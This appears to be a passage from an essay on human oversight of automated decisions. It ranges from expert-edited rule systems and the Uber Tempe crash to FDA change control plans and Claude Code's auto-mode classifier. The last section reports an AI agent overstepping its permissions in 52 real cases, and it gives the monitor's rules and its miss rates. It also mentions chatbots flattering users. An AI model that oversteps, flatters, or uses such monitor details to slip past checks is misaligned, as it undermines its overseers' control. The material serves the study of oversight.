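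Richards illustrates it with a knowledge base that contains the rule "if it croaks, it is a frog". The system also stores the case that prompted the rule, its "cornerstone case", which here is a frog that croaks and breeds in water. If the next case is a toad that also croaks and breeds in water, but has short back legs and black spots, the system wrongly concludes that it is a frog.

The expert enters "toad" as the right answer and picks a feature that separates the toad from the stored frog, say the short back legs. The system adds an exception beneath the original rule:

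- If it croaks, conclude "frog".
  - Except if it has short back legs: conclude "toad".

The frog rule stays as it was. The system checks the exception only when the frog rule applies, so the correction can't affect short-legged animals that don't croak. The system still classifies the stored frog as a frog, and the toad becomes the cornerstone case for the new exception. If a short-legged frog turns up later, the system will misclassify it, and the expert will add an exception to the exception. In the purest form of the method, nobody deletes or edits a rule.

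The protection covers only the stored cases, not every case the system once got right. Still, most ways of editing a rule base offer less protection, and the expert gets it without having to understand the other rules.

In the benefits office, the delivery rider's claim could become the cornerstone case for an exception to the "pay" rule that changes the conclusion to "investigate" if the latest statement covers less than a full month. But ripple-down rules only combine features the system already has, so someone would first have to add a feature for the period each statement covers.

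The method had its greatest success in pathology laboratories. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, which St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used from 1991 to 1995. A registrar (a doctor in specialist training) built about 2,000 rules, all but about 200 of them while the system was in daily use. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. PEIRS went out of use because the hospital's new information system couldn't send it cases.

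Members of the PEIRS team then helped found a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems. By the company's own figures, more than 90 sites have used its software, with over 800 knowledge bases that produce more than 28 million patient reports a year. The largest knowledge base has about 16,000 rules. Another grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules to it in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The median time to add a rule is a minute or two, because the pathologist has already noticed what is unusual about the case and only has to select it on the screen.

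Compton, Peters and colleagues (2011), in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, used the company's logs to show that experts kept adding rules for years, and did so quickly however large or old the knowledge base was. Such evidence is rare because it comes from real people using a system that changed as they used it. But Compton owns a small share of the company, and logs of how fast people add rules don't show how often the resulting reports are right. Compton and colleagues also leave open whether experts in other fields would keep adding rules for so long.

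The same figures make it less clear that these pathologists are in the loop. Across the company's customers, over 80% of patient-specific reports go out without needing a person to validate them. The pathologists guide the system by writing its rules, but they make no decision on most reports. In Baum and Laux's terms, their oversight is mainly anticipatory and asynchronous.

Outside medicine, a project at IBM offers some evidence that human concepts carry over well to new conditions. In 2010, researchers there compared ripple-down rules with learned models of the time at cleaning up Indian street addresses. The methods did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses from all over India. This is probably because people wrote the rules with an idea of what an address is, while the models had only picked up local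 patterns.

Even so, the method has spread mostly by personal contact. In every known industrial use except one, someone who already had direct experience of ripple-down rules had promoted them. Perhaps people have to try the method to see its appeal. Or perhaps few other fields have data as tidy as a pathology laboratory's. The software can use a hormone level as a number, just as the pathologist does, but someone would have to teach it to interpret a photograph of a crumpled payslip.

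### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The oldest objection to this view is that experts cannot put much of what they know into words. Schmid (2021), in *Reconciling Knowledge-Based and Data-Driven AI for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. People recognise faces and ride bicycles without being able to say how, and a specialist's judgement can become so automatic that it feels like intuition. If the view depends on people writing down what they know, it may fail on the tasks that most need an expert.

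Schmid responds by dividing the work between experts and machine learning. Experts may not be able to formulate every rule for a diagnosis, but they recognise errors and can correct them. A neural network can learn the perceptual part and act as a sensor for the rules. In one of Schmid's examples, a rule assigns a tumour to a particular stage if tumour tissue touches fat. A network could learn from labelled scans to tell the two tissues apart, the part specialists find hardest to describe. Software can also induce the rule itself from examples, and specialists can still read it and disagree with it.

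This answers the objection that experts would have to write everything down, but it puts the knowledge they can't articulate into the network, which nobody can read. A pathologist can dispute "tumour touches fat" but can't inspect how the network classified a patch as fat. A caseworker who feels uneasy about a claim without knowing why can only reject the result, which gives the network no more information than an ordinary label would.

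Schmid also describes the opposite mistake, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati named "Polanyi's revenge". Organisations turn procedures they have already written down into training data, then train a model to relearn them. The benefits office would make this mistake if it replaced its two rules with a network trained to imitate ten years of payments. The change would not improve the system's perception, and it would remove the only part that a caseworker can edit.

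### A shared vocabulary for learned systems

By 2019, this division of work had become a research programme. *HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019) sets out the aims of a European project whose first research area was human-in-the-loop learning, reasoning and planning. The plan calls for "hybrid representations", which combine symbols that people can understand with the numerical patterns that networks learn. People would be able to add categories, causes and common sense while the system was learning, and the system's knowledge would keep evolving as it acted and interacted with people.

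Under the plan, systems would also learn from feedback of the form "this is wrong because…". For the rider's claim, the caseworker could enter "this is wrong because the statement covers two weeks" instead of just choosing "investigate". TEIRESIAS took much the same kind of feedback forty years earlier, but it could store the answer as a rule, whereas a system with a neural network has to work out which of its many weights the sentence should affect. Crowley and Lukowicz report no experiments and acknowledge that researchers have no consensus on how to join the symbolic and statistical parts.

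Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, require only that the system communicate in human concepts. Its internal reasoning can take any form, as long as an interface translates explanations and advice into symbols that people already use. Otherwise, people would have to learn the machine's internal representations or exchange raw images, videos and movements with it. Kambhampati and colleagues think this would be far too tiring for any complex task that people normally discuss in words.

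They split the work of building such an interface into three problems:

- **Collecting the concepts.** These can come from users, developers or documents about the field. Abstractions that the machine invents for its own efficiency may make no sense to people.
- **Grounding them.** The system has to connect each word to what it detects, for instance by training a classifier on examples that do and don't fit the concept. The aim is to match the user's understanding of the word, and the result is "noisy at best".
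- **Expanding the vocabulary.** The first list will nearly always be incomplete, so the system needs a way to notice that a concept is missing and get it from a person.

One of their own systems shows how the last problem might become apparent. A user asks why the AI chose a different plan from the one they expected. The software samples the AI's behaviour, builds a partial model of it from the user's concepts and searches that model for a reason, such as a condition that the expected plan would have violated. If it finds none, the vocabulary may lack a word the explanation needs. The benefits office could take that as a signal to add "statement covers a full month".

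Kambhampati and colleagues also consider an AI that is better than people at its task. Human vocabulary might then be too limited for a useful explanation, and the system would have to teach people new concepts. This would weaken the case for human control, since people would be judging the system in terms it had taught them.

They wrote before language models became everyday tools. People can now give a system advice in ordinary English and get a fluent explanation back, which makes the interface much easier to build. Grounding remains a problem, because a model can use the phrase "income has fallen" correctly in conversation without having based its decision on that concept.

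The machine gives people explanations, and people give the machine advice. Which of the two matters more depends on who makes the decision. Natarajan and colleagues distinguish human-in-the-loop systems, in which people assist the machine, from AI-in-the-loop systems, in which the machine assists people, who could carry on without it. In education, they would let an AI grade assignments with advice from a teacher, but would have the teacher revise the curriculum with analysis from an AI.

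When people assist the machine, their advice may be biased or even malicious, so designers have to consider how far the system should trust each adviser. Transparency matters more when the machine assists people, because they may misread its output. Natarajan and colleagues add that one kind of system is often part of the other. Checking for drug interactions is well defined enough for a machine to lead, but it is part of a diagnosis that a doctor should lead.

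The benefits office has the same structure. Caseworkers help the network recognise a fall in income, and the network helps them decide the claim. If the office trains the network on concept corrections, a caseworker who changes "income has fallen" to false acts in both systems at once. The change affects the rider's claim today and how the network reads other people's payslips next month.

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) is the most recent attempt to combine these pieces, and it builds on Kambhampati and colleagues' argument. Its framework centres on a store of "Shared Knowledge", which holds rules, concept hierarchies and graphs of related facts. Every human and every AI component can consult the store, and the human experts can change it at any time. A knowledge extractor also adds to it automatically from data and past results.

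Two "delegators" control when a person takes part. One checks each case before the AI processes it and may assign it to a human expert. The other checks the AI's output and may send it to a person for review, typically because the AI's confidence is low. Scaraggi and colleagues apply the design on paper to driving and to security alerts. In the driving example, one rule hands control to the AI when the driver's fatigue passes a limit. In the security example, new knowledge about threats goes into the shared store, and an analyst reviews the alerts the AI can't rank reliably.

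The framework gives people a clear place to edit the system's knowledge, but software decides when they see a case. That is risky when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. If the benefits office sent a caseworker only the claims on which the system was less than 80% sure, the rider's claim, at 81%, would go straight to payment. Scaraggi and colleagues ran no experiment with real or simulated people. They say that expert knowledge is expensive to collect and that researchers are far from solving the grounding problem. They consider continuous learning central to the framework but don't work out how it would operate.

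### What the view has to assume

People can guide a system through shared concepts only if the concepts mean what people think they mean. This is nearly automatic in a pathology laboratory. In the benefits office, the system's "income has fallen" might mean "the latest total is smaller than the one before". That matches the caseworkers' meaning until someone submits a two-week statement, and the name on the screen would look right even then. When a system reaches correct answers through concepts that have the wrong meaning, researchers call it a reasoning shortcut. Schmid likewise warns that explanations can be wrong and can create unwarranted trust in the system.

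Edits also have to take effect. When Davis added a rule to MYCIN, the program used it in its next run. In Kambhampati and colleagues' design, the model that a person reads may only approximate the one that makes the decisions, so editing the readable model has no effect unless the system also applies the change to the other. Scaraggi and colleagues similarly point out that rules used only as penalties during training encourage the network to comply but don't guarantee it. Methods that train a network on corrected explanations as well as corrected answers also rely on the network learning what the person intended.

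Finally, both of these things have to remain true as the system and the world change. Even written rules can become hard to understand. MYCIN's experts were sometimes astonished by an old rule and couldn't see why anyone had added it, so TEIRESIAS required a reason for every change and stored it with the author's name, the date and the patient's case. Such a record helps the next person understand the rule, but it can't stop a learned concept from changing. If the office writes an exception for the rider in March, its wording will be the same in June, but the office will have retrained the network three times by then, and "income has fallen" may apply to a different set of claims.

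## Third view: a human in the loop mostly lends legitimacy to flawed systems

Supporters of the first two views want to repair bad oversight with better working conditions or more readable software. Critics think bad oversight does damage in the meantime. If a benefits office can answer every complaint about its network by pointing to the caseworker's signature, it has less reason to find out how often the network is wrong. It can also blame the caseworker when an error gets through.

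### Why oversight rules might backfire

Green (2021) makes the argument most fully in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which collects 41 laws, guidance documents and other papers that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. Fourteen stress that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm, and ten of those concern controversial American tools for criminal justice and child welfare. The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

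All of these policies depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that people mostly can't. Like Article 22, rules against "solely" automated decisions can be met on paper by adding a token reviewer. They also don't cover the many high-stakes systems in which an official already makes the final decision.

Discretion helps only if officials use it well. American judges often overrule risk scores that favour release, and are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Police in London instead trusted live face recognition too much, judging three times as many of the computer's matches to be correct as actually were.

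Rules that require meaningful human input usually set much the same conditions as the first view: authority, understanding and independence from the system's output. Judges already have the authority. Explanations are meant to provide the understanding, but they can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation. Automation bias undermines independence, and it persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the output.

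Most of this evidence comes from real people working with tools that stayed the same throughout, and it predates today's language models. It is also mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

Green then argues that a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none, because it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise have questioned. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. It still let judges use the score at sentencing, provided they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

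Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and it is useless if it never does. This is a little harsh, since a score could matter in other cases without having mattered in this one. But the court had been worried about the score itself, and the warnings did nothing to improve it.

Front-line staff then tend to get the blame. Detroit police arrested a man based on a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the three companies behind the system also blamed the investigators. The investigators had done a poor job, but they hadn't chosen the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

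The second half of this argument has less support than the first. Green shows officials citing human discretion to defend a tool, but it is much harder to show that they would otherwise have abandoned it. Loomis comes closest to showing this, because the court made discretion a condition of its approval.

### Proof before adoption

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than automating everything. The critique covers only human judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so people could still govern algorithms in other ways. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all. It would also need evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without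 approval.

The benefits office could produce such evidence with a trial. It would give caseworkers old claims with known correct answers, show them the network's result on only half, and count the wrong decisions in each half. If caseworkers did no better with the network, the office wouldn't adopt it. As things stand, the delivery rider has to live with the error and then find someone to correct it.

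Monthly retraining would soon make this evidence outdated, as it does any test of the caseworkers, so someone would have to decide how much the system can change before it needs a new trial. The approval stage also relies on people, and councillors given one evening to read a 200-page report could approve it without proper scrutiny, much as a tired caseworker would. They would at least be judging one system at length instead of hundreds of claims a day.

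### The person nearest the accident

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave the blame problem its name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for something they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. One of them pulled the nose up when it needed to go down. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped, so the warning came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. American headlines focused on the pilots, although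 Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and was replacing the sensors on its planes, but had not yet reached this one.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technician had no way of knowing, and that investigators had months to find the fault before the story became public. An operator is most likely to be blamed after a sudden, public accident in which they could apparently have intervened.

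### Tempe, 18 March 2018

In one such accident, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and cameras.

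| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It returns to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | It changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and a one-second wait begins |
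| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The wait ends, an alarm sounds and the software starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that Herzberg was crossing. It also couldn't predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

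Uber made the car wait one second deliberately, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator in emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the wait began. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

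Vasquez had spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber helped create the conditions for this failure. It concluded that humans are "very poor" at watching automation for faults. About five months before the collision, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, even though occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. The NTSB's chairman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019),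 called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" at the company.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019), but prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone, and that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone.

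The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's definition. The Air France pilots had to make sense of contradictory warnings, whereas Vasquez had a clear view, a working brake and three weeks of training. She could have looked up, and it wasn't a mistake to hold her responsible for not doing so. But she hadn't chosen to work alone or to switch off the Volvo's automatic braking, and nobody faced charges over those decisions.

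In the terms of the first view, Vasquez had power and knowledge but lacked self-control, and Uber had designed her job in a way that made this likely. The software didn't change during the trip, though Uber was still developing it. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second wait. It also installed cameras that send an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. Some of these changes took new engineering, but Uber could have kept the second operator all along.

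### Where the loop doesn't close

Wilson and colleagues object to the word "loop" because they think people blur two of its meanings when describing decision systems. A thermostat's loop brings back the result of each action, whereas a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" only passes on information and usually doesn't expect you to act. Wilson and colleagues call this blurring "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because it makes a system sound supervised without showing what the person does.

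Their main point is that decision systems take in information from many sources, but nobody routinely reports the outcome back to those sources. In the benefits office, the caseworker signs the rider's claim. If the office discovers the overpayment in the autumn, another department writes to ask for the money, and the caseworker never learns that signing was a mistake.

This is slightly too sweeping for an office that retrains its network every month, because that office does have a real loop. But the network is retrained on the caseworker's answers, whether or not they were right. When the caseworker misses the two-week statement and signs, "pay" becomes the correct answer for that claim in the training data, and the network learns to repeat the error.

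Wilson and colleagues also think the law rewards companies for having a person present. One example is the word "solely" in the GDPR. Another was a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which would have excluded systems in which a human played a role and so given companies a reason to say that theirs had one. The EU withdrew that proposal in 2025. Judges can look past a token reviewer, as they did when Uber closed drivers' accounts, but only if somebody brings a case.

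They suggest asking whether the person takes part in training or in decisions, what effect that person has, and whether anyone has evidence of it. They think humanwashing is likely when the person has no evident effect on decisions. The test is useful, but their paper is an argument about language and doesn't survey systems in use, so it can't show how common humanwashing is.

### Jobs other than catching errors

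Green judges human reviewers mostly by whether they improve decisions. The law may want other things from them. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine kinds of role, which would look roughly like this in the benefits office:

| Role | What the caseworker would do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and cases that don't fit the rules |
| Resilience | Stop the system or take over when it fails |
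| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person, not a file |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that a human was involved |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job that automation would otherwise remove |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the system |

A caseworker who catches few errors may still do some of these jobs well, but other jobs are closer to what the critics complain about. A caseworker who is there to be accountable can become a moral crumple zone, and one who is only a stand-in is what Wilson and colleagues call humanwashing.

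Crootof, Kaminski and Price think lawmakers often add a person without deciding which of these roles they want. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers assume the combination will have the strengths of both, but it may create new problems. The roles can also conflict. A caseworker who takes time to listen to claimants has less time to check documents. The scholars therefore want lawmakers to regulate the person and machine together, including the person's working conditions.

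### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of oversight can reply that the bad implementations critics have found don't refute the idea. *Formalising human-in-the-loop* supports this with a distinction from computability theory, the mathematics of what a procedure can compute. In the weakest arrangement, the system always produces its own answer and a person only monitors it. In another, the system ends by putting one question to a person, whose answer is final. In the most involved, the system can consult the person repeatedly before it finishes. The benefits network might then have the person check whether a statement covers a full month before it concludes that income has fallen. These arrangements differ greatly in safety and legal status, so the failure of one is weak evidence against another.

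This reply works against the view that oversight can never succeed, but Green doesn't quite hold that view. Green calls it an open empirical question whether oversight can be improved, and mentions promising designs, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Green doubts current practice, in which agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people, then ask those same people to check the predictions. The reply doesn't justify existing policies, most of which don't require anyone to show that a particular arrangement works. It also can't be tested if its defenders can call every failure a bad implementation, so an office that wants to use it should say beforehand what result would count against its design.

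Another reply is that someone whose rent depends on a decision may be owed a person who will listen and can take unusual circumstances into account, even if human review never improved accuracy. Green accepts much of this, writing that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. So there is a reason to keep people involved that doesn't depend on error rates.

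It supports a conversation with someone who has the authority to change the outcome, ideally before the decision takes effect. It doesn't justify the caseworker's signature, because the caseworker may never speak to the rider. Many laws offer human review only after the decision takes effect and on request, and Green objects that this leaves people to notice the harm and ask for help themselves. Review on request would also miss the rider's case, because the network's mistake led to a payment and the rider has no reason to complain until the office asks for the money back.

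*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that both sides focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. Banks argues that professional expertise exists only through relationships, so the quality of oversight depends on how the people who use a system deal with one another, with its developers and with those affected by its decisions. A risk score that looks certain may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so.

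The Tempe crash offers some support. The NTSB thought that a second operator would have kept watch too and reminded Vasquez of her responsibilities. Managers may also belong on Banks's list, since if supervisors had regularly watched the footage, they could have spoken to Vasquez weeks earlier.

The benefits office needs such relationships too. A caseworker who notices that part-month statements cause trouble can fix one claim, but only the developers can change the network, so caseworkers and developers have to talk. This is especially important when the network changes every month and the caseworkers are the first to see what has gone wrong.

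But Banks's essay presents an untested theory, and the study of language models concerned flattering chatbots, which are very different from a network that reads payslips. Close colleagues can also share a blind spot or cover for each other. Good relationships would not answer Green's complaint either if managers could still adopt a bad system and blame the staff. The theory could at least be tested by having several offices use the same software while only some held weekly meetings between caseworkers and developers. An auditor could then compare how many wrong payments each office made.

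## Fourth view: people should set limits in advance and machines should check the cases

If people rarely catch an algorithm's mistakes, as Green argues, one response is to stop asking them to check every output. On the fourth view, people should decide beforehand what a system may do and how it may change, and software should apply those limits to each case. Baum and Laux would call setting these limits anticipatory oversight.

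In a June 2026 interview with The Register, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against having people approve each action an AI agent takes, such as running a command. "Humans are not terribly consistent," Brandwine said, as quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. According to Brandwine, people who have to approve actions over and over do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Brandwine compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, misses a real emergency.

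Brandwine is arguing from experience, not from a study. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) also points out that Amazon sells AI services, and that its customers could run far more agents if nobody had to approve each step. Brandwine may still be right, but the argument needs evidence from other sources.

### A rule set for the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office stops requiring a caseworker's signature on every claim, and its managers write these limits instead:

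| Kind of limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The system may pay a claim by itself if "pay" is at least 90% likely and the supplement is no more than 500 a month. |
| | It must send every other claim to a caseworker. It may not refuse a claim or demand money back. |
| Stops | Automatic payments stop if more than 65% of a week's claims come out as "pay" (the usual figure is 60%). |
| | They also stop if a person checks 50 of the week's automatic payments and finds three or more mistakes. |
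| Changes | A retrained network may go live if it makes no more mistakes than January's version on 1,000 old claims with known answers. |
| | A manager must approve any new concept, rule or type of document, and any change to these limits. |

The network gave "pay" a probability of only 81% for the delivery rider's claim, so the claim goes to a caseworker. This is partly luck, because if the network had given the same wrong answer a probability of 95%, the system would have paid the rider, and the cap of 500 would only have limited the loss.

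The managers also have to decide how sensitive the stops should be. Suppose 2% of automatic payments are normally wrong and the person checking them always notices the errors. The three-mistake rule would then halt payments in about 8% of ordinary weeks, or about four times a year. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the rule would halt them in about 89% of weeks. Waiting for a fourth mistake would reduce the false alarms to about one a year, but it would also reduce the chance of halting payments in a week with the higher error rate to 75%.

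The comparison with January's version matters because small losses add up. If each new network's accuracy only had to be within one percentage point of the previous month's, accuracy could fall by 12 points in a year without anyone breaking the rule.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates some medical devices this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so manufacturers generally have to apply again when they make significant changes. That suits hardware better than software that manufacturers expect to retrain. In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and the FDA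 authorises them along with the device. The plans are optional, and the FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

In a webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials went through the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether the manufacturer will make the change manually or the device will update automatically, and whether the change applies everywhere or only at some sites.
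- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It compares every modified version with the unmodified device, much as the benefits office compares each network with January's.

When an update is ready, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change, whether the update followed the planned methods, and whether it met the pass marks. If the update passes all three checks, the manufacturer records the change and releases it without a new application. If it fails any of them, the manufacturer will probably need to apply, because a plan only covers changes that would otherwise have required an application.

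The FDA's example is a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make it faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag) stay above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the system, makes it 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and releases the new version. The manufacturer then wants to change the dose of the imaging drug that patients receive with the system. The plan doesn't cover changes to the dose, and this one could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

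The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a few specific changes that they can test, and to keep the device within its intended use. It will consider automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe a real update under such a plan. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious lung disease, from chest scans. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when that information is missing. The researchers ran both versions on stored scans from 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. No doctors used the software in the test.

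The plan required evidence that the new version's sensitivity was no more than 10 percentage points worse. The new version found 37 of the 83 cases and the old one found 34, a difference of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1), so it passed easily. This is good evidence that the update did little harm, but weak evidence that it helped. The margin is also generous, because with a large enough sample, a version that missed eight more of every hundred patients with the disease could have passed.

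Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 28% of those, the public information left out at least one of the four elements the researchers looked for, such as how the manufacturer would tell users about a change. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two counts evidently used different sets of devices.

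### Planned changes in EU law

The EU's AI Act similarly allows planned changes to high-risk systems in every sector. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that this means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

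*Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, applies the same idea to systems that keep learning after sale. Their changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. A system that learns continuously has no finished new version to test before release, so in practice the provider has to set limits on how far its performance may change and then monitor whether it stays within them.

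The Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be, and Khan and Saeed (2026) report in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that this was still unsettled after the EU amended the Act in July 2026. Until standards are available, they would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters the clinical performance recorded in a device's documentation. CERRE gives the harder example of a retailer that retrains its hiring software on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE wants official guidelines to settle such cases, and notes that providers can meanwhile choose how broadly to describe their planned changes. A provider that describes them very broadly may avoid later assessments without having thought carefully about any particular change.

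Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's legal duties. If the benefits office bought its network from a supplier and retrained it in ways the supplier hadn't planned for, the office could become responsible for the whole assessment.

### Checking an agent's actions

A change control plan governs versions of a system, but a single version of an AI agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask users for permission before it ran commands or changed files, and they approved nearly every request. In "auto mode", a second model checks the actions instead.

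Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this works. The agent can read files freely and edit those in the project folder, where users can review and reverse the edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, which is also a Claude model. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first blocked.

The classifier works from more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, switching off logs or sending data to a service the user never named. It then applies a short list of exceptions and takes the user's request into account. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), the classifier should block it from deleting the shared copies on a server, because the user may have meant only the local ones. The agent receives the reason for the block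 and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to go back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses in return for far fewer interruptions. It says that someone who already reviews every action carefully would arguably be worse off with auto mode.

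Few people seem to be that careful. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 of the testers (13.6%) blocked it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Only six of the commands that testers blocked got past the classifier, so using both would have raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point over the classifier alone.

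The testers were real people, but they worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. An engineer looking after their own company's database might do much better. The study also didn't test how well either kind of review works as the agent changes. Anthropic, which benefits when customers run its agents for longer, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

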